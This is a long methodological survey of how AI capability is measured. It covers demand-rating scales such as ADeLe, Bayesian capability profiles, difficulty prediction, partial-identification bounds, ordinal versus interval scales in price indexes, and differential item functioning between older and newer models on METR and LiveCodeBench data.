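To find a system's level on one scale, such as knowledge of natural science, the analyst takes four steps:

1. Run the system on all the rated questions.
2. Keep only the questions on which no other demand has a higher rating than natural science.
3. Plot the success rate at each level and fit a logistic curve.
4. Read off the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

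For Meta's Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, about 3,800 questions remained after the second step, and the curve crossed 50% at level 4.3. The model answered 62% of these questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues point out that adding 500 copies of every level-5 question would lower this average to below 40%. The success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would the estimate of 4.3. Accurate ratings thus solve the problem of the two scores of 70.

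Doing this for all 18 scales gives a profile. Among the 15 models that Zhou and colleagues tested, knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Models that reason at length before answering did better at logic and mathematics. They also did better at understanding other minds, which surprised the researchers.

The second step compares levels across scales, so it works only if a 4 for natural science is about as demanding as a 4 for logic. It also keeps questions with equal ratings on both scales, which can give a model that is poor at logic too low a score for science.

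*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* applies ADeLe to later models and finds almost entirely linear progress. The scales have no upper limit, but the paper reports that no question is rated above 5, which weakens its estimates for the strongest models. The questions are also text-only, and the study leaves out several model families, including Claude.

### Predictions on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

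Zhou and colleagues trained a small statistical model, which they call an assessor, for each language model. The assessor uses a question's 19 numbers to predict whether the language model will answer correctly. The researchers compared these assessors with others that used numerical summaries of the question's wording, and with language models they had trained to make the same prediction.

On new questions from familiar benchmarks, the ratings separated successes from failures about as well as the best alternative, and the predicted probabilities were considerably more accurate. On tasks and benchmarks that the assessor had not seen in training, the ratings predicted outcomes substantially better than any alternative. Zhou and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that a need for level-4 logic means much the same across benchmarks, whereas wording associated with failure in one benchmark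 may be unrelated to failure in another.

This is good evidence that the ratings contain information about which tasks are hard for AI systems. It is weaker evidence for the 18 separate abilities, because the assessor learns directly from the ratings and does not use the capability profile. Zhou and colleagues can also predict success by comparing the profile with the demands, but they consider the assessor better. They add that atypicality, volume and guessing, which are not cognitive abilities, account for an important share of what is predictable.

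### Separating two abilities

ADeLe treats each scale separately. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* instead puts all of a task's demands into a single model, a "measurement layout" that links task features and abilities to the chance of success. In its main example, a simulated agent has to reach a reward behind one of three walls. The agent must understand that a hidden reward still exists, remember which wall hides it and find a way there. If it fails, the cause could be a weakness in any of these abilities.

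A simplified version with only memory and navigation shows how the inference works. Suppose a strong ability meets a task's demand 90% of the time and a weak one 20% of the time, and that all four combinations of strong and weak are equally likely before the test.

The agent first attempts five tasks that need both abilities, succeeding on the first and failing the other four. If one ability is strong and the other weak, the agent's chance of success on each task is 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%. The probability of these results is then 0.18 × 0.82⁴, or 0.081, whichever ability is weak. The results therefore suggest that at least one ability is weak, but they don't identify which.

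The agent then attempts five tasks with equally long routes but with the reward in plain view, and fails only one. The probability of that sequence of results is 0.9⁴ × 0.1 if navigation is strong and 0.2⁴ × 0.8, about 51 times smaller, if it is weak. Bayes' rule multiplies the two sets of probabilities and rescales the products to add up to 100%.

| Agent's abilities | After the mixed tasks alone | After both kinds of task |
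|---|---|---|
| Strong navigation, weak memory | 41% | 96% |
| Weak navigation, strong memory | 41% | 2% |
| Both weak | 17% | 1% |
| Both strong | 1% | 1% |

The second kind of task separates the abilities because it removes one demand and leaves the other unchanged. If every task that needed either memory or good navigation needed both, no number of tasks could separate the two abilities.

The researchers applied a fuller version to 68 entrants in the Animal-AI Olympics, a contest in which agents search a 3D arena for rewards. They used 69 tasks to estimate each agent's navigation ability, visual ability, any preference for left or right, and noise level. Navigation ability has the same units as the distance to the reward, so no rating scale is necessary. Agents with middling scores sometimes differed noticeably in navigation and vision. The best agent succeeded 99% of the time, and its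 estimates were at the top of the range.

### Abilities that compensate for each other

The worked example multiplies the two chances because neither ability can replace the other. Good navigation doesn't help an agent that goes to the wrong wall. But if the agent had time to look behind all three walls, good navigation could make up for a poor memory, and an average of the two abilities would describe its performance better.

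The choice of rule makes a large difference. Suppose an agent's navigation is 3 logits above what a task demands and its memory is 3 logits below.

| How the abilities combine | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Average of the two margins | 50% |
| Soft minimum, which gives most weight to the weaker ability | 9% |
| Product of the two separate chances | 4.5% |

The rule for combining abilities also affects what an analyst infers from a score. If a system solves half of a set of tasks and has the same margin on both abilities, averaging implies that each ability equals its demand. Multiplication implies that the system meets each demand 71% of the time, which puts each ability 0.88 logits above its demand. To find out which rule is right, testers can lower the demand on one ability while holding the other demand fixed. Success keeps rising if the abilities compensate for each other and soon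 levels off if they don't.

### Capability profiles for workplace tasks

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, a study from August 2026, combines ADeLe's rubric method with this kind of Bayesian model. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash each rated more than 19,500 questions from 22 benchmarks for 18 capabilities. The researchers dropped two capabilities, including attention, because the two raters' rankings for them were almost unrelated. They merged the other 16 into eight because hard questions tend to need many abilities at once, so the 16 would have been hard for the model to separate.

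The model takes the margin between each capability θₖ and the rated demand dₖ, and combines the margins with a soft minimum:

logit(probability of success) = a − ln(average of e^(−(θₖ − dₖ)))

The average covers the capabilities that the question requires. A large negative margin dominates the average, so the weakest relevant ability largely determines the result. The intercept a shifts the logit of success by the same amount on every question.

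The researchers chose this form partly through simulation. They invented 20 agents with known capabilities, generated the agents' answers and checked how well the model recovered the capabilities. They compared five settings between pure averaging and a near-minimum, and chose the one that gave the best result for its worst-recovered capability. This choice makes the profile easier to estimate, but it does not show whether real AI systems fail in this way, because the same model generated and analysed the answers. The researchers acknowledge this limitation.

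They then profiled six systems from Google and OpenAI. The averages across the six include these:

| Capability | Accuracy on questions that need it | Estimated level |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (general knowledge) | 59.0% | 5.59 |
| Language | 58.8% | 4.02 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 56.8% | 1.22 |
| Object permanence | 45.8% | 0.29 |

Semantic memory and instrumental reasoning are more than four levels apart, although accuracy on the questions that need each differs by only two percentage points. Over 90% of the questions need both, so the accuracies could hardly differ much. The gap comes from the pattern of failures across questions, and its size depends on the soft-minimum rule. The figure of 5.59 is an extrapolation, because no question reaches level 5 on any capability. The results can show that general knowledge rarely holds these systems back, but not how much of it they have.

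To connect the profiles with jobs, the researchers collected 410 usable questionnaires from workers in six fields. Each worker picked five important activities and, for each one, divided 100 points among the five capabilities that mattered most. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked as the most suitable system for all 18 activities. These scores can rank systems but can't give a probability of success, because how important a capability is to a job differs from how much of it the job demands. For example, planning may be the most important part of a job that needs only simple plans.

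### Why the overall level needs an anchor

If each system has its own intercept, the scale can be shifted separately for each system, because a lower intercept can offset higher capabilities. The results therefore determine a system's relative strengths and weaknesses, but not whether it is good or bad overall.

The simulation supports this. With a free intercept for each agent, the correlation between true and estimated values was 0.92 for the shape of the profile and 0.12 for its overall level. When the researchers used the estimates to pick the better of two agents for a task, they were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

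The correlation for the level is so low because the software attributes almost all of a difference in average capability to the intercept when the data fix only the sum of the two. The software starts with a plausible range for each unknown number. The standard deviation is 5 for the intercept and 0.8 for each capability, or about 0.28 for the average of eight capabilities. Bayes' rule assigns most of any difference in the sum to the number with the wider range, so the capabilities' share is 0.28²/(0.28² + 5²), or about 0.3%. An agent that is one level better at everything would therefore appear about 0.003 levels better, which ordinary estimation error easily hides.

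If all 20 agents share one intercept, raising it by 1 means every agent's capabilities must be lowered by 1, so the differences between agents stay the same. The correlation for the overall level rises to 0.98, as high as when the researchers gave the software the true intercept. The share of correct comparisons rises to 90%.

The anchor assumes that two systems with the same margins have the same chance of success. Anything else that raises or lowers a system's results on every question counts as capability. Suppose two systems are equally capable, but one often writes its answers in a format that the scoring program rejects, which lowers its chance of success by one logit on every question. The shared intercept would make that system look one level worse on all eight capabilities. The simulation could not expose this problem, because the researchers gave all 20 agents the same intercept.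 Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall lead over the other five systems therefore depends on the anchor, but its relative strengths do not.

### Predicting difficulty from the task itself

Predicting difficulty directly from a task's description would avoid the effort of writing rubrics. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* tries this for 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks. The target is each task's Rasch difficulty, calculated from the results of 497 combinations of model and scaffold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first writes out its reasoning about each task without attempting the task. The predictors include the length of the description and how uncertain several small language models are about each next word of that reasoning. The procedure uses about 25 times fewer tokens than ten attempts at each task.

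The rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty was 0.399 within benchmarks the predictor had seen and 0.225 on benchmarks it had not. On the unseen benchmarks, the correlation for text length alone was 0.101. In a related test on unseen benchmarks, the predictor picked the harder of two tasks about 60% of the time. Its predictions may help benchmark builders sort candidate tasks roughly, but they are far too inaccurate to convert a score into a measure of capability.

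Other measures can make such predictions look much better. AUC, a common one, is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen failure. A predictor that gives every task the same difficulty still reaches 0.715, because stronger systems succeed more often. One that gives each task its benchmark's average difficulty reaches 0.806, although it can't rank tasks within a benchmark. ADeLe trains a separate assessor for each model, so differences between models can't inflate its AUC. Differences between benchmarks could still inflate any method's AUC on familiar benchmarks, which is a reason to give more weight to ADeLe's results on unfamiliar ones.

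The researchers also suggest that a large gap between predicted and actual difficulty could help identify faulty tasks. Their two examples from SWE-bench Verified come from an OpenAI audit. One task lacked necessary information and was much harder than predicted. The other showed signs that models had seen it in training (contamination) and was easier than predicted. But the predicted difficulty was 0.05 for both, so the gaps add little to the results themselves. With predictions this weak, most large gaps will come from the predictor's errors.

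### Difficulty for people and for AI systems

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) contrasts psychometric difficulty, which depends on test-takers' results, with demand in ADeLe, which is defined by a rubric. A question therefore has a rated demand, a difficulty for people and a difficulty for AI systems, and these can differ.

Language models are poor at estimating how hard a task is for people. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) asked more than 20 models how hard exam questions would be for students. The rank correlation between the models' estimates and real student results averaged less than 0.50, according to The Decoder's *The "curse of knowledge" means smarter AI models don't understand*. GPT-5 scored 0.34 and the older GPT-4.1 scored 0.44. Most models easily answered the medical questions that people failed most often.

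*Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency with 1,443 reading and writing questions from a college admission test. At its default setting, GPT-5 labelled none of the hard questions as hard, and GPT-5.4 recognised fewer than 5% of them. GPT-4.1 did best among the large models, with an agreement score of 0.578 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). ConvBERT, a much smaller model that the researchers had trained on similar questions, reached 0.625. Asking the models to answer as a weak student had mixed effects, although it helped GPT-5 considerably.

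These failures do not refute ADeLe, because its raters have an easier task. GPT-4o compares a question with written descriptions and examples, and does not have to predict who would get it wrong. Zhou and colleagues expect ratings to improve as language models do, but the GPT-5 results are a reason to check each new rater against people before it replaces an old one.

The Decoder reports that, in the study by Li and colleagues, the models' ratings of how hard tasks were for students predicted the models' own mistakes barely better than chance.

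Even if human experts perfectly rate what a task demands of people, their ratings could be wrong for AI systems. The workplace study gives the example of programming, for which people rely heavily on planning and practised skills, while AI systems often succeed by matching statistical patterns. A rubric could give a programming task a high rating for planning even though a system with little planning ability solves it easily. The analyst would then credit the system with planning ability it doesn't have, and might predict that it will succeed at an unfamiliar task that does require planning.

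## Claiming only an order or a range

If evaluators cannot defend the assumptions behind estimated difficulties, human completion times or demand ratings, they can still report a range of capability values, or just which of two systems is more capable.

### The case against a single number

Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact findings that rest on unsupported assumptions. He thinks they are so common because scientists reward strong new findings and the public wants simple answers. A developer who simply assumes that new tasks are as hard as old ones makes the same mistake.

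Researchers often defend such assumptions with Occam's razor, the rule of choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data. Manski knows of no serious reason to believe that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and he argues that researchers need not choose a single hypothesis. People who disagree about strong assumptions can all accept a range based on weak ones, and anyone willing to assume more can narrow that range.

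Another common practice is to try several strong assumptions and report how much the answer varies. In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, Manski and Molinari (2020) object that those assumptions may all be unrealistic, so the true value could lie outside the reported spread. For example, METR's alternative curves for Claude Opus 4.6 all relied on the same recorded task lengths, so errors in those lengths could leave the true horizon outside the curves' spread.

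### Worst-case bounds

Suppose a system attempts 1,000 tasks and the evaluators grade 600 of them, of which it solved 480. The other 400 have no grade, perhaps because the runs crashed. The success rate is 80% among the graded tasks, but the overall rate also depends on u, the unknown success rate among the ungraded ones:

overall success = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × u = 0.48 + 0.4u

Since u, the success rate on ungraded tasks, can be anything from 0 to 1, overall success lies between 48% and 88%. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, shows that data like these are consistent with every value in the range and none outside it. The range is as wide as the ungraded share, here 40 percentage points, so running more tasks won't narrow it if 40% of them still go ungraded.

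An evaluator who reports 80% is assuming that u is also 80%. The graded results can't refute this assumption, because it concerns only results that nobody saw. It would be easy to defend if the evaluator had picked the 600 tasks at random. Otherwise, it may be safer to assume only that the ungraded tasks are at least as hard as the graded ones. Then u is at most 80%, and the upper limit falls to 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 80%. The lower limit stays at 48%, because the system might still have failed every ungraded task.

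*Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) narrows worst-case bounds by assuming a limit on how selective the testing was. An evaluator could similarly assume that the log-odds of success on the ungraded tasks are at most one lower than on the graded ones.

| Assumption about the ungraded tasks | Overall success |
|---|---|
| None | 48% to 88% |
| At least as hard as the graded tasks | 48% to 80% |
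| At least as hard, but by no more than one logit | 72% to 80% |
| Equally hard | 80% |

Manski and Molinari applied this reasoning to COVID-19 in April 2020, when Illinois had tested about 0.5% of its people, Italy 1.2% and New York 1.7%. With no assumption about untested people, the possible infection rates spanned more than 98 percentage points in each place. The authorities mostly tested people who had symptoms or had been close to an infected person, so Manski and Molinari assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people. This lowered the upper limit to 52% in Illinois, 51% in Italy and 65% in New York, while the lower limits stayed below 1%. They also allowed for false negatives by assuming that 10% to 40% of people who tested negative were infected. Evaluators could make a similar allowance for a scoring program that sometimes rejects correct answers.

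Those ranges are very wide, but they still corrected a misleading figure. In Italy, 12.5% of people with confirmed infections had died. The bounds put the death rate among all infected people at no more than 8.6%.

The statistician William Cochran helped propose a similar worst-case analysis for surveys in 1954, but by 1977 he thought the resulting values too large to be useful. But whether a range is too wide depends on the decision. Suppose a firm that uses a system gains one unit for each percentage point of its success rate above 60% and loses one unit for each point below. If the range is 48% to 88%, the firm could lose 12 units by using the system or miss out on 28 by rejecting it. One rule that Manski considers reasonable, minimax regret, is to choose the option whose largest possible loss compared with the best choice is smallest. Under this rule, the firm should use the system. A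 firm that could not survive a loss of 12 units would need a different rule.

### From uncertain difficulty to a range of capability

Even if evaluators grade every task, they may know only roughly how hard the tasks are. Suppose a system solves 70% of a set of equally hard tasks, and their difficulty b is between −0.5 and 0.5 logits. In the Rasch model, capability is then 0.85 + b, or between 0.35 and 1.35 logits.

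If instead half the tasks are two logits above the mean and half are two logits below it, the range becomes 1.2 to 2.2. An evaluator who isn't sure whether the tasks vary that much or not at all must report 0.35 to 2.2.

Sampling error widens these ranges. With 100 equally hard tasks, the standard error of the logit is about 0.22. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors beyond each end of the range, from −0.08 to 1.78. Imbens and Manski's method, which Ogut and Yin also use, extends only about 1.64 standard errors beyond each end when the range is this wide, because the true value cannot be near both ends at once. The resulting interval is −0.01 to 1.71. With 10,000 tasks it shrinks to 0.31 to 1.38, but it stays at least one logit wide however many tasks are used.

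### When two systems can still be ranked

Suppose systems A and B attempt the same set of equally hard tasks, and A solves 80% while B solves 70%. With the same uncertainty about difficulty, A's capability lies between 0.89 and 1.89 and B's between 0.35 and 1.35. The ranges overlap, but A is still ahead by 0.54, apart from sampling error, because the difficulty of the shared tasks cancels out.

Subtracting the ends of one range from the ends of the other would hide this. It gives a gap between −0.46 and 1.54, because each end of that range assumes easy tasks for one of A and B and hard tasks for the other. Manski calls such a range an outer bound. It contains the true gap but can be wider than necessary.

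If A and B attempt different sets of tasks, and the difficulty of each set is separately uncertain by half a logit, the range from −0.46 to 1.54 is correct and the evaluator cannot rank them. A would need to solve about 87% of its tasks for the evaluator to be certain that it is ahead of B.

Sometimes even worst-case bounds are enough to rank systems. Suppose a third system, C, attempts the 1,000 tasks from the earlier example, and the evaluators grade 900 of its runs and find that it solved 40% of them. Its overall success rate is between 36% and 46%. The other system's minimum is 48%, so C did worse on these tasks no matter what happened in the ungraded runs.

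### Bounds from several imperfect measures

Ogut and Yin show how to get a narrow range when an analyst has several measures of one hidden quantity but does not know how any of them is scaled. Their hidden quantity is each occupation's exposure to AI, meaning how far current AI could be applied to its tasks. If the hidden quantity were an AI system's capability instead, several benchmarks could take the place of their exposure scores.

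They wanted to estimate β, the change in employment after 2022 that goes with one unit of exposure. Across six exposure scores, the estimates ranged from −0.262 to +0.023 in the same data on US workers. To combine the scores, Ogut and Yin split them into two groups and average each group. If the averages M₁ and M₂ rise in a straight line with exposure, with unknown slopes c₁ and c₂, and exposure has a variance of 1, then:

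cov(employment, M₁) = βc₁
cov(employment, M₂) = βc₂
cov(M₁, M₂) = c₁c₂

Multiplying the first two covariances and dividing by the third gives β², because the unknown slopes cancel. The sign of β comes from the sign of the first two covariances.

If the scores are curved functions of exposure, the result is slightly wrong. Ogut and Yin prove that when each score's curvature is at most B times its slope, the true β differs from the estimate by at most a fraction Δ, ignoring smaller terms:

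Δ = B²(κ₄ − 1 − κ₃²)/8

Here κ₃ and κ₄ describe the skewness and tail heaviness of the exposure distribution. In their data, B is 0.415, κ₃ is 0.133 and κ₄ is 1.591, so Δ is 1.23%. The estimate of −0.239 therefore becomes a range from about −0.242 to −0.236. Because B is squared, halving the permitted curvature would make the range a quarter as wide.

The method requires the errors in different scores to be unrelated, but errors in benchmark scores may be related, since one training method can raise a model's scores on several tests. With at least four scores, analysts can estimate B from how the scores bend relative to one another, but not from a bend that all the scores share. When Ogut and Yin gave every score the same curvature in a simulation, their method estimated almost no curvature. The same limitation would apply to benchmarks that all exaggerated recent progress in the same way.

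The 1.23% is also a small part of the uncertainty in their application. Sampling error widens the range to between −0.419 and −0.064. They excluded the one score with a positive coefficient because it appeared to measure something different. Leaving out the pandemic years changes the estimate to 0.042, which is indistinguishable from zero. They do not claim that AI reduced employment.

### The same order with different spacing

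Any increasing transformation of a capability scale keeps the order of the systems, but it can change the apparent rate of progress. Suppose the best models in three successive years have capabilities of 1, 2 and 3.

| Scale | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Apparent progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 2 | 3 | Steady |
| Square of capability | 1 | 4 | 9 | Speeding up |
| Square root of capability | 1 | 1.41 | 1.73 | Slowing down |

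A rank correlation between any two of these scales is exactly 1, so it cannot tell them apart.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, shows how much this can matter in practice. The paper estimates how fast the price of AI fell between January 2025 and July 2026, after adjusting for improvements in the models. Zhu fits a capability scale to benchmark scores and then measures how much more developers charge for more capable models. The adjusted price change is:

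change in average log price − price gradient × change in average capability

The price gradient is the increase in log price that goes with one unit of capability. It depends on how far apart the models are in capability, not only on their order.

Ten benchmarks link older models to newer ones on Zhu's scale. Six of them worked differently for models from different years, even after allowing for capability. This could mean that newer models had seen the questions in training, although models from different years also differ in other ways. Zhu refitted the scale without those six. The two scales ranked 496 models almost identically (rank correlation 0.998), but the adjusted price fell much more slowly on the new one. Zhu repeated the comparison with three ways of handling errors in the capability estimates.

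| Handling of errors in capability | Yearly fall in log price, all ten benchmarks | Without the six | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.51 (0.30 to 0.74) |
| Pull imprecise estimates towards a group average | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.59) |
| Draw random plausible values, as planned in advance | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 (−0.32 to 0.67) |

A fall of 0.89 is about 59% a year, and a fall of 0.38 is about 32%. Almost all of this difference comes from the price gradient, which roughly halves without the six benchmarks. Whether the gradient rises or falls over the period also depends on them. When Zhu ignores errors in capability, the gradient falls from 1.24 to 0.63 with all ten benchmarks but rises from 0.27 to 0.49 without the six.

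With the method Zhu planned in advance, the difference could be due to chance. That method understates the gradient because the random draws ignore prices, and Zhu does not know which of the three methods is right. The results therefore give good reason to distrust the size of the price fall, but they do not show that the slower rates are correct.

Zhu's other checks on the scale could not have revealed the problem, because they were rank correlations, which test only the order of the systems. Capability on the scale had a rank correlation of 0.88 with release date and 0.93 with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Zhu concedes that almost any competent measure would pass these checks.

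### Whether general capability has a vertical axis

A more radical objection is that no chart of general AI capability has a meaningful vertical axis. Such a chart can show that one model is better than another, but it can't show whether progress is speeding up, because nobody knows whether equal vertical distances represent equal improvements.

A test score is different from what the test measures, and both are different from what people care about. A translator who scores 90 on a vocabulary test is probably better than one who scores 60. But it doesn't follow that the first is 50% better at translating, or that a rise from 60 to 75 reflects as much improvement in translating as a rise from 75 to 90. A loose connection between scores and ability is enough to infer a probable order, but the connection must be almost exact to infer that equal differences in score mean equal differences in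 ability.

Item response theory does not remove this difficulty. In the Rasch model, a one-logit gain in capability multiplies a system's odds of solving any given task by about 2.7. But those odds apply to tasks of the kind tested, and general capability could rise faster or more slowly. The spacing between systems also depends on assuming that the same type of curve relates capability to success on every benchmark. If each benchmark can have its own increasing curve, the results usually establish only the order of the systems.

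Benchmark designers also add new kinds of tasks as models improve, because they want tests that distinguish current models. If the newer tests separate models more sharply than the fitted curves allow for, steady progress can look like an acceleration. If two indexes changed in this way at the same time, their agreement would not confirm that the acceleration was real. Ogut and Yin's method cannot detect this kind of shared bend.

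Time horizons have a natural unit, but treating hours as units of capability leads to odd conclusions. METR estimated time horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. If hours were equal units of capability, this update would have added more than all earlier progress in AI combined. On a logarithmic scale, the increase was little more than one doubling.

Defenders of capability scales can reply that a scale needs only to predict well. Early thermometers filled with different liquids also disagreed about the spacing between temperatures, and physicists gradually found a scale that fitted their laws. Testers can use a fitted scale to predict an AI system's success rates on tasks left out of the fit. If the distances between systems and tasks are badly wrong, many of those predictions will be wrong.

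This is a good reason to use a scale for predicting success, but it does not show whether progress is accelerating. As with the exponential version of the Rasch model, an analyst can stretch the scale, adjust the formula to match and make exactly the same predictions. Successful predictions therefore support the scale and formula together, but not the shape of progress plotted on that scale. A claim about an observed quantity is safer, for example that success on a fixed set of tasks rose by 10 percentage points one year and 20 the next. That success rate accelerated whichever capability scale the analyst uses.

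### Uses that need only an order

Many practical questions do not require distances between systems.

| Question | What the answer requires |
|---|---|
| Which of two systems is better at this work? | An order |
| Did an update make a system worse? | An order |
| Is a system above the level at which a developer requires safeguards? | A range entirely above or below that level |
| How many months behind the leader is a developer? | An order and release dates |
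| Is capability growing faster than before? | Distances |
| How often will a system succeed at harder tasks? | Distances between the system and the tasks, and a curve |

Measuring a developer's lag in months requires only a ranking of models by capability, because an analyst can look up when the leading developer first had a model at least as good. Dividing a gap in index points by yearly progress also estimates the lag, but that calculation depends on the spacing between scores.

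Price changes can also be measured using only the order of models by capability. Zhu tracked the cheapest model among those above the median capability of January 2025, and its log price fell by 0.46 a year. This figure was the same in every random draw of the capability estimates because the same models were always the cheapest. With a higher cut-off, at the 75th percentile, the yearly fall ranged from 0.22 to 1.45 across the draws because errors in capability changed which models qualified. A measure based only on order can therefore still be very uncertain when systems are close to the cut-off. It also covers less of the market than Zhu's main index, since it follows only the cheapest model above one level.

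## Whether one difficulty scale fits every system

Even a plain ranking of systems assumes that tasks that are hard for one system are hard for the others. If one developer's systems read diagrams well and another's read them badly, a task with a diagram has no single difficulty, and the ranking depends on how many such tasks the benchmark contains. Difficulty can also change between generations of models, as it seemed to for six of the benchmarks in Zhu's price study.

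### Differential item functioning

A task shows *differential item functioning* (DIF) if it is easier or harder for one group of systems than for another group of equal capability. The groups might be developers, or older and newer models. Formally, task j is free of DIF if, for every capability θ and every group g:

P(success on j | θ, g) = P(success on j | θ)

A difference in raw success rates doesn't establish DIF, because newer models may solve a task more often simply by being more capable. Analysts therefore add a term to the Rasch model:

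logit(probability of success) = θᵢ − bⱼ + δⱼg

δⱼg is the extra log-odds of success that group g has on task j at equal capability. If δⱼg is 0.4, a system in group g that would otherwise have a 50% chance of success has about a 60% chance.

The results determine these terms only relative to one another. Suppose newer models do 0.4 logits better on hard tasks than their results on easy tasks predict. An analyst could instead estimate their capability as 0.4 logits higher and conclude that they do 0.4 logits worse on easy tasks than that estimate predicts. Both descriptions predict the same results, so the analyst has to choose some tasks as anchors and assume they have no DIF.

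### How a slope can look like DIF

Even with good anchors, DIF is easy to confuse with a task's slope. Suppose that, judged by easy tasks, an older model has capability 0 and a newer one has capability 2. On a hard task, the older model succeeds 5% of the time and the newer one 35%, a rise of about 2.4 logits. If α is the hard task's slope, then:

2α + δ = 2.4

One equation can't determine two unknowns, and every row below fits the results equally well.

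| Slope of the hard task (α) | DIF in favour of the newer model (δ) |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | +0.8 |
| 1.0 | +0.4 |
| 1.2 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.6 |

An older model with capability 1 would separate the two, because it differs from the other older model only in capability. It should solve the hard task about 12% of the time if the slope is 1, 14% if it is 1.2 and 18% if it is 1.5. Telling 12% from 14% would take roughly a thousand attempts or more.

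Real data rarely include enough such models, because most older models are weak and most newer ones are strong. Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CurveShift*, tried to estimate slope and DIF together and found that the sign of δ depended on the software's starting values.

They also tested the common shortcut of fitting the two-parameter model without a DIF term and then checking whether newer models do better on hard tasks than the fit predicts. In simulated data with a true δ of 0.5, this gave an estimate of only 0.016, because the fit had already accounted for the extra successes by raising the newer models' estimated capability, lowering the hard tasks' estimated difficulty and steepening their slopes.

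### The apparent shift in METR's data

If newer models have improved most on hard tasks, a single capability number understates their progress on those tasks. METR's results seem to show this uneven improvement. Meng and colleagues grouped METR's tasks by human completion time and measured how fast success rates rose, in percentage points per year, before and after OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024.

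| Human time | Before | After | After, as predicted by a Rasch model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 10 | about 0 | 2 |
| 1 to 4 minutes | 18 | 17 | 31 |
| 4 to 15 minutes | 12 | 22 | 29 |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 6 | 37 | 39 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 3.5 | 27 | 26 |
| Over 4 hours | 0.3 | 21 | 13 |

The fastest gains moved from tasks of a few minutes to tasks of 15 to 60 minutes. But the Rasch model in the last column has no differential item functioning (DIF), and its fastest gains are at the same task length.

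This happens because the logistic curve is steepest in the middle. If capability rises by one logit a year, success on a task rises by about 25 percentage points a year when it is near 50%, but by only about 5 points a year when it is near 5% or 95%. As systems improve, success on short tasks levels off near 100%, while longer tasks reach the steep part of the curve. The fastest gains in success rate therefore move to harder tasks, even if systems improve by the same number of logits on every task.

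The Rasch model does not fit exactly. It overestimates the yearly gain on tasks of one to four minutes by 14 points and underestimates the gain on the longest tasks by 8. As tasks lengthen from one minute upwards, the error shifts steadily from overestimate to underestimate. Newer AI models may therefore have improved somewhat more on long tasks than a single capability number would imply. However, they almost always ran with newer scaffolds, so it is unclear from METR's data whether the models themselves caused any extra improvement.

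### Three steps on LiveCodeBench

Meng and colleagues used LiveCodeBench, in which models write a program directly from a problem statement, without a scaffold. Its 1,055 problems come from human programming contests and have difficulty labels that do not depend on AI results. Overall success rates are 83% on the 322 easy problems, 45% on the 383 medium ones and 18% on the 350 hard ones. Of the 66 models, 14 came out before September 2024.

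The analysis has three steps:

1. Estimate each model's capability from the easy and medium problems alone, then freeze it. Success on hard problems can no longer raise a model's capability.
2. Choose a slope for the hard problems and keep it fixed, so that it cannot change to absorb the DIF.
3. Fit the results on the hard problems, with a separate constant cⱼ for each problem's difficulty and one effect δ for all the newer models.

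The formula for the third step is:

logit(probability of success) = α_hard × θᵢ + cⱼ + δ × newᵢ

Here newᵢ is 1 for models released from September 2024 onwards and 0 for older ones. The easy and medium problems are the anchors.

Because the frozen capabilities contain some error, the method slightly overestimates δ. When Meng and colleagues simulated results with no true effect, the method gave an estimate of 0.08 at a slope of 1. Correcting for this bias lowers the main estimate from 0.45 to 0.40.

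| Assumed slope of the hard problems | Era effect δ, in logits | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | +1.35 | +1.15 to +1.58 |
| 0.83 | +0.74 | +0.48 to +0.99 |
| 1.00 | +0.40 | +0.16 to +0.67 |
| about 1.22 | 0 | |

An effect of 0.40 raises the chance of solving a hard problem from 18% to about 25%. Each increase of 0.1 in the assumed slope lowers δ by about 0.2, which implies that the newer models are about two logits more capable on average, as in the worked example. More of their advantage on hard problems therefore comes from higher general capability than from this effect. The effect also changes the spacing between difficulty levels more than their order. Medium and hard problems are about 1.3 logits apart in overall success, so hard problems remain harder after a shift of 0.4.

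Meng and colleagues call a slope of 1 conservative because they estimate the real slope at 0.83, and a lower slope gives a larger effect. However, their method also returned 0.83 in a simulation where the true slope was 1. If that simulation is a fair guide, equal slopes are a reasonable central assumption but not an especially cautious one. The effect would disappear if hard problems were about a fifth more discriminating than the others.

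Another check needs no assumption about the slope. Meng and colleagues matched older and newer models with similar results on easy and medium problems, and found that the newer ones had 1.84 times the odds of solving a hard problem (0.61 logits higher). This supports a real difference between the generations. But only the weaker of the newer models have older counterparts, so the check cannot confirm the effect for the strongest ones.

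### How much depends on OpenAI

OpenAI made 18 of the 66 models. Leaving them out lowers the uncorrected effect from 0.45 to 0.15, while leaving out any other developer's models gives an effect between 0.44 and 0.55.

The confidence interval also depends on whether the aim is to generalise to new problems, new models or new developers. Meng and colleagues resampled the data at each of these levels, among others.

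| What they redrew | 95% interval for δ |
|---|---|
| Problems | +0.16 to +0.67 |
| Models | +0.09 to +0.60 |
| Model families, by developer | −0.25 to +0.73 (uncorrected) |

With only eleven families, the last interval is wide and includes zero. The results do not show that the effect would appear in models from developers outside the sample.

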